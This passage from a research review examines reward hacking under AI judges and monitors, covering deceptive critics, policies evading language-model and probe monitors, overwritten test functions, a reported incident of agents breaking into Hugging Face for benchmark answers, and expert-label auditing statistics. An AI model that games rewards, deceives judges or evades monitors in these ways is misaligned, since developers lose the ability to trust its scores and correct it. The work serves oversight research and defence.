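The word limit on critiques was essential. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The policy was solving nearly two thirds of the problems when training began, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. A developer who saw only the judge's scores at the start of such a run might think the policy had got worse, when it was the critic that had changed.

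This happens because the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct. In most runs the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. Instead, it sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem, such as whether numbers had to be real. The judge was usually not misled. For example, when the critic claimed that a correct solution about geometric sequences contradicted itself, the judge reworked the algebra and accepted the solution.

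A weaker judge was easier to mislead. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with the judge's reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the policy had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. The judge's verdicts were still more reliable over the run than they were without a critic. Letting the policy reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

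Without a critic, the weakened judge was also hacked sooner than the unweakened one. That fits the view that a larger capability gap makes hacking worse, but weakening a judge both widens the gap and lowers its accuracy, and Wang's experiment could not separate the two causes.

A policy can keep improving while a critic lowers its score. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work in which the policy's accuracy rose even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. This can happen as long as J, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers (t) minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones (f), stays positive. Suppose a critic lowers t from 0.90 to 0.30 and f from 0.40 to 0.10, which leaves J at 0.20. If the policy's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% over the same period, the judge's overall acceptance rate falls from 70% to 24%, and it would be a mistake to read that fall as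 reward hacking.

How much this matters depends on the critic's purpose. In training, the developer keeps the policy and discards the critique, so Kenton and colleagues will tolerate a critic that exaggerates if the policy's own solutions improve. The developer uses a held-out judge only for its score, so a critic that may agree with the answer, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, is a better choice than one that always argues against it. The developer should still use hidden anchors to check how the critic affects t and f.

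Rewarding a critic for honesty may not be enough, because a critic can recognise a good solution and still fail to convince a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for labelling solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its verdict.

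### Solutions that are easier to check

Developers can also train the policy to write solutions that a weaker judge can follow. This may become more important as models improve, because earlier research found that larger models' outputs are harder to criticise. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues did this with prover–verifier games, in which they repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method optimises for readable reasoning and not for the truth of the conclusion.

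Making solutions readable can reduce accuracy. Kenton and colleagues required the policy to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Without a critic, this policy reached a lower peak accuracy than the policy that wrote freely, and its accuracy then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the policy put effort into formatting that would otherwise have gone into the maths.

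A readable solution can still be wrong. The instructions in the main experiments already told the policy that the judge might be less capable and that the policy's reasoning had to be exceptionally easy to follow. The wrong solution to the letter problem met that standard, and the judge restated every step before passing it. Readability helps when a judge would otherwise reject good work it can't follow, but it does little when the judge accepts bad work because it fails to question an assumption.

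Showing the judge two solutions side by side didn't help either. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the judge that saw one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that the judge would spot the flaws in a wrong solution by comparing it with a correct one.

### Larger capability gaps

The capability gap in the Google DeepMind experiment was fairly small. To study how oversight changes as the gap grows, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured gaps in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player facing an opponent rated D points higher wins with probability

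1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Evenly matched players each win half the time, while a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared four games: a debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and a war game. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given capability gap, but that success declined in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

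The study also considered nested oversight, in which a model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Intermediate models can help by making each step easier, but each one adds another chance of failure. Suppose the rules of a debate give the overseer a 400-point advantage, so that it has an even chance against a system rated 400 points higher. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step has a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 58% of the time. With three evenly spaced intermediate models, each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

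In games where an overseer must catch an opponent trying to deceive it, the success rate mostly measures how well the overseer avoids accepting work it should reject. An overseer that distrusted everything could score well while rejecting a great deal of good work, so the success rate is a limited guide to how a weak judge treats real improvements.

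## How should false alarms be weighed against missed hacks, and what can expert labels settle?

When a missed hack would do much more harm than a false alarm, a developer should act on a score gap even if the gain is probably genuine. The easiest useful step is often to have experts read a small sample of outputs. Thirty reliable labels can be enough to tell a large gain from a hack if the experts read outputs on which the two judges disagree. Measuring the policy's exact quality takes far more labels, and using a weak judge alongside the experts barely reduces how many are needed.

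### From a score gap to a decision

Let p be the probability of hacking before the developer sees the held-out scores, so the odds of hacking are p/(1 − p). If the scores show a gap, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of hacked runs that produce a gap divided by the share of genuine runs that do. If p is 0.5, and 90% of hacked runs and 30% of genuine runs produce a gap, a gap raises the odds from 1 to 3 and the probability of hacking to 0.75.

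The starting probability, p, depends on how easily the policy could find a loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without countermeasures, every run on hard problems ended in hacking, as did 60% of runs on an easier set. These environments had a known, easy-to-reach loophole, so the figures are too high to use as p for training in general. If p were only 0.1, the same score gap would raise it to 0.25.

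Whether that is high enough to act depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA, the cost of a missed hack C_M, and the current probability of hacking P. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)·C_FA and carrying on has an expected cost of P·C_M, so acting is cheaper when

P > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed hack does 4, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.2. The developer should therefore act at a probability of 0.25, even though three out of four such alarms would be false. This assumes that acting prevents all the harm from a hack. If it prevents only half, the benefit is 2 instead of 4 and the threshold rises to 0.33.

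A score gap is weaker evidence when a less capable held-out judge rejects more genuine gains or misses more hacks. The next table uses made-up rates and a starting probability of 0.5 to show how this affects the decision.

| Held-out judge | Hacked runs with a gap | Genuine runs with a gap | P after a gap | P after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly capable | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Rejects more genuine gains | 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
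| Also misses more hacks | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.2, only the first judge affects the decision. The second judge's score still changes the probability, but the developer should act whether or not there is a gap.

In Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three judges assessed code changes from 35 agents that had attempted the same 250 software issues. Tests determined which changes counted as working. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed changes from the weaker half. They also accepted the stronger agents' working changes more often, but by a smaller margin. These judges would therefore be more likely to miss a hack than to raise a false alarm.

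The opposite error occurred with two customer-service agents. One scored nine points higher than the other on the reference reward, but a judge ranked it lower for a procedural habit that the reward ignored. Both results compare finished agents, so they don't give likelihood ratios for a training run.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm wastes the computation spent on a good run and delays or discards a real improvement. It can also damage the next run, because a developer who changes the reward to penalise a new kind of solution may teach the policy to avoid its best solutions.

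A missed hack leaves the developer with a model that is worse than its scores suggest, and later training may build on the hack. Wong and colleagues cite research in which models progressed from simple hacks to complex ones, and other work in which hacking led to broader misalignment. They also mention a suggestion that reward hacking could explain a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

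The harm done by a missed hack or a false alarm depends on the stage of training and the use of the model. Missing a hack in a small research run may do no more harm than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Missing one just before releasing a medical model might do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 0.05.

The evidence needed also depends on the response. A developer can pause for a day to read outputs even when the probability of hacking is low, because little is lost if the alarm is false, but abandoning the run needs much stronger evidence.

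### Stopping, reverting and penalising

Stopping training prevents further damage but leaves the developer with the latest checkpoint, which may already be hacked. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint can undo the damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak training judge, reverting from the final checkpoint to step 200 would have recovered 1.6 points on HealthBench. With the strong training judge, the policy was still improving at the final checkpoint, so reverting would have lost progress.

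A developer who rolls back a model can limit the harm from a false alarm by saving the later checkpoint. Deciding how far to roll back is harder. The checkpoint with the highest held-out score is the right choice only if the held-out judge is right, which is in dispute. If a search of the outputs finds a suspected exploit, the last checkpoint before it spread is a better choice. The developer also has to close the loophole, or the policy will probably learn to exploit it again.

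A developer can also keep training and penalise suspicious outputs instead of reverting. Wong and colleagues tried this with two kinds of monitor. One was a 235-billion-parameter language model that read the policy's answers. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of honest outputs and subtracted reward from any output it flagged.

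Most runs still ended in hacking, because the policy learned to evade the monitor. Under the language-model monitor, the share of hacked programs with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and more of them printed labelled test results. The monitor missed hacks with these features more often than hacks without them.

Even at 70% accuracy, simulated monitors whose mistakes were random matched or beat the real monitors, which were at least as accurate before training. Accuracy on fixed examples was also a poor guide to which language model would work best as a monitor. Four models had similar accuracy before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with the original monitor.

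Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, but with the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the policy produced almost only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged outputs from training without penalising them. Screening with probes stopped the policy from learning to disguise its activations, although the policy could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Screening made no difference with language-model monitors.

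They recommend setting monitors to catch more hacks even if they also flag more honest outputs. In their medical environment, the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. More sensitive monitors, combined with easier training problems and other improvements, cut this behaviour by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a run without the loophole. Accuracy fell by about one point with the probe as monitor and did not fall with the language model as monitor.

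So false alarms about individual outputs can do little harm, at least when the monitor is a much larger model than the policy. But if the policy has surpassed its monitor, the flagged outputs may include its best work, and penalising them would teach the policy to stop producing them. Screening would be safer because it would only withhold the reward.

### Sending outputs to experts

Experts can correct the reward as well as diagnose the problem, but correcting it usually takes many labels. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that often collapse when trained to agree with their own majority answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

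In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step slowed learning but avoided a lasting plateau. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) cites a more hopeful result, that checking only some outputs is enough if the correction is stronger than the pressure to hack. In simulations with small neural policies, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that hacks became less common as the checked set covered more of them.

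Diagnosis takes far fewer labels, and we can calculate its value from the earlier costs. At a 0.75 probability of hacking, acting immediately has an expected cost of 0.25, because there is a one in four chance that the alarm is false. A developer who would lose $100,000 by abandoning a good run should therefore be willing to pay up to $25,000 for labels that settle the question.

### Which outputs should the experts read?

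Experts should mainly read outputs that the training judge accepts and the held-out judge rejects. Either the training judge has accepted bad work or the held-out judge has rejected good work, and the predictions of these two explanations differ most on these outputs.

In the earlier example, the held-out judge's acceptance rate falls from 48% to 42%, so it rejects 58% of the later outputs. For simplicity, assume that the training judge likes all of them. If quality has fallen to 0.31 and the held-out judge's error rates have not changed, about 5% of the rejected outputs are good:

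(1 − 0.90) × 0.31 / 0.58 ≈ 0.05

If quality has risen to 0.60 and the judge now accepts only 57% of good outputs, about 45% of the rejected outputs are good:

(1 − 0.57) × 0.60 / 0.58 ≈ 0.45

Experts who reliably labeled 30 outputs would therefore find about 2 good ones in the first case and 13 in the second. A developer who inferred a real gain from six or more good outputs would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. If the 30 outputs were instead chosen at random from the whole run, the experts would find about 9 good ones in the first case and 18 in the second, and a developer using the best cutoff would be wrong about 5% of the time.

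The experts should also read some outputs that the held-out judge accepted, because a hack may have fooled both judges. The next table gives the expected results for each explanation of the fall to 42%.

| What happened | Good among 30 rejected | Good among 30 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Quality fell to 0.31, error rates unchanged | 2 | 20 |
| Quality fell to 0.13, and the hack partly fools the held-out judge | 1 | 8 |
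| Quality unchanged, judge rejects more good outputs | 5 | 21 |
| Quality rose to 0.60, judge rejects many more good outputs | 13 | 24 |
| Quality rose to 0.60, judge makes more errors of both kinds | 18 | 19 |

Experts can distinguish gains from hacks by labeling the rejected outputs, and can find a hack that fools both judges by labeling the accepted ones. If they found five good outputs among the rejected ones, the developer would still be unsure, because that result is consistent with a harsher judge and no change in quality, but could also occur by chance after a small gain or loss in quality.

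In a real run, the training judge will also reject some outputs, which experts can usually skip because training does not reinforce them. The experts should read a random sample of the rest without knowing either judge's decision or which checkpoint produced each output. They should also label a sample from the start of training, because even a judge whose error rates never change will wrongly reject some good work.

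### How many labels does an exact score take?

The 30 labels are enough to tell the two explanations apart because the explanations predict very different results. Estimating quality takes many more labels, about 1,000 on randomly chosen outputs for a 95% margin of error of 3 percentage points if the true quality is 0.60.

A judge can reduce this number through prediction-powered inference, which adds a correction to the judge's average score. If the judge accepts 42% of all outputs, and experts accept 18 percentage points more than the judge on a random labelled sample, the estimate is 60%. The estimate is correct on average even with a poor judge, because the labelled sample measures how far off the judge is.

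The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the same Matthews coefficient that Kenton and colleagues tracked in their experiments on training with a critic. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. In the example where quality rose to 0.60 and the judge accepted 57% of good outputs, ρ² is about 0.13. A hundred labels would then be worth about 115.

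*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's outputs are, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

For example, suppose a policy gets 80 out of 100 answers right and the judge grades 80 of them correctly, so each makes 20 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 20 bad answers and also 20 good ones. A rejected answer is then as likely to be good as bad, and each expert label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.6 labels used alone. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It is still right 80% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

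The limit applies to any method that is correct on average, if true scores are pass or fail and the developer picks the outputs to label uniformly at random. It doesn't cover a judge that is much better at checking than the policy is at solving. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy can make each label worth up to four labels used without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where a judge compares chatbots' answers. With the judge's help, each label was worth less than two labels alone, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. A judge that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but each label was still worth less than two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from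 each rarely beat the limit for leading models.

The savings can be even smaller when comparing two checkpoints. Li found that adding a judge to 80 labelled software issues narrowed the interval for the difference between two agents by only 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would. Two versions of an agent usually solve mostly the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on a few tasks, and the judge may be unreliable on those.

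Targeting disagreements also helps less with this kind of estimate. On 80 web tasks, labelling more of those where the judge gave two agents different verdicts narrowed the interval by 8% compared with ignoring the judge, while random sampling combined with the judge's verdicts narrowed it by 13%. Reading disagreements is a good way to find out why two judges differ, but it is not a quick way to get an exact score.

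### Correcting the score with measured error rates

A developer can also use labels to estimate how often the judge accepts good outputs (t) and bad ones (f), then correct its acceptance rate (a) with the earlier formula, q = (a − f)/(t − f).

The rates must come from the current policy. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error from reusing old ones. If t and f have changed by Δt and Δf, the estimate is wrong by

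[q·Δt + (1 − q)·Δf] / J

where q is the current quality and J is the old value of t − f. In the running example, q is 0.60, t has fallen by 0.33 and J was 0.70, so the estimate is about 29 points too low. The judge's extra rejections lowered the raw score by only 20 points. Dividing by J made the error larger.

Li measured the effect on 20 pairs of agents, most of them successive versions of the same product. The difference in the judges' raw scores was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting it with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of the increase came from noise in the estimated rates, which the formula also magnifies.

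Measuring the rates again avoids this bias but removes much of the saving, because the new labels already give a direct estimate of quality. In the running example, labeling 100 randomly chosen outputs from the later checkpoint gives a direct estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. The formula's standard error from the same labels would be about 12 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, because J has fallen to 0.37.

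Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Noisy but Valid* when testing whether a model's failure rate was below a set limit. Using the judge's estimated error rates worked better than using the human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Every practical method did worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

Shen and colleagues improved on such estimates by restricting t and f to ranges that fit the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they estimated separate rates for outputs with different levels of judge confidence. The labeled outputs still have to come from the model under evaluation. Newly measured error rates are therefore most useful for showing how the judge has changed.

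Ameur and colleagues recommend a randomised audit, which doesn't rely on the judge's error rates. Each output has a known chance of going to an expert, and a statistical model predicts whether it is good. If no expert checks an output, the developer uses the prediction as its score. If an expert does check it, the developer subtracts the prediction from the expert's label, divides the difference by the chance of a check, and adds the result to the prediction.

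For example, the model might give a good output a 30% chance of being good, and the output might have a 20% chance of going to an expert. The output counts as 0.3 if no expert checks it and as 0.3 + 0.7/0.2 = 3.8 if one does. The average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 1, which is the correct value for a good output even though the prediction was poor. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, this method was biased by less than 0.3 points. The old-rate correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

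An audit can check outputs with higher probability when the two judges disagree about them, so the same audit can both diagnose the run and estimate its quality. Every output needs some chance of being checked, because otherwise the audit could never find a hack that both judges accept.

Developers should also decide in advance when to stop collecting labels. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, evaluators recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every output. The intervals contained the true values at every check in only 53.5% of trials. A method designed for repeated checks raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. The method assumes a fixed policy, so each checkpoint needs its own sequence of labels.

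### More judges can add little evidence

Held-out judges often make the same mistakes, which limits what a developer can learn by adding more of them, even if doing so seems cheaper than hiring experts. Suppose three judges each show a gap in 90% of hacked runs and 30% of genuine ones. If none of them shows a gap and their errors are independent, the probability of hacking falls from 0.5 to 0.003. If they always make the same mistakes, it falls only to 0.13, as it would with one judge. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would be far too confident that the run was sound.

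Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine leading models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation r is

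k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent voting would have achieved.

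Choosing more capable judges may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the models compared pairs of answers. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model was only about 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for three leading models from different companies.

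Training can increase the overlap between judges' errors. In part of Wong and colleagues' experiment, the monitor that supplied the penalties lost 43% of its accuracy as the policy learned to evade it, and three other models not used in the training lost 30% to 34%. When several judges reject an output, a trusted label is therefore more useful than another judge's agreement.

### When the experts are weaker than the policy

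The calculation with 30 labels assumes that the experts are always right. If they instead accept 70% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, they would accept about 10 of the 30 rejected outputs in the hacked run and 14 in the genuine one, rather than 2 and 13. Chance could easily explain the difference between 10 and 14.

Even capable experts disagree. Li reports that two experts who assessed the same 84 attempts at web tasks agreed on 89.3% of them. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to human raters. If the raters are less accurate than the policy, their opinions can at most halve the number of accurate labels needed, no matter how many opinions they give.

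A developer can test the experts by mixing answers already known to be good or bad into their sample, without marking them, and measuring how often the experts accept each kind. Extra time, software tools or a critique from another model may improve their accuracy, and the developer should test them again with that help.

If the experts cannot tell good anchors from bad ones, their labels should barely change the probability of hacking. If that probability stays at 0.75, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed hack, the developer should treat the run as hacked, despite a one in four chance of discarding a real improvement.
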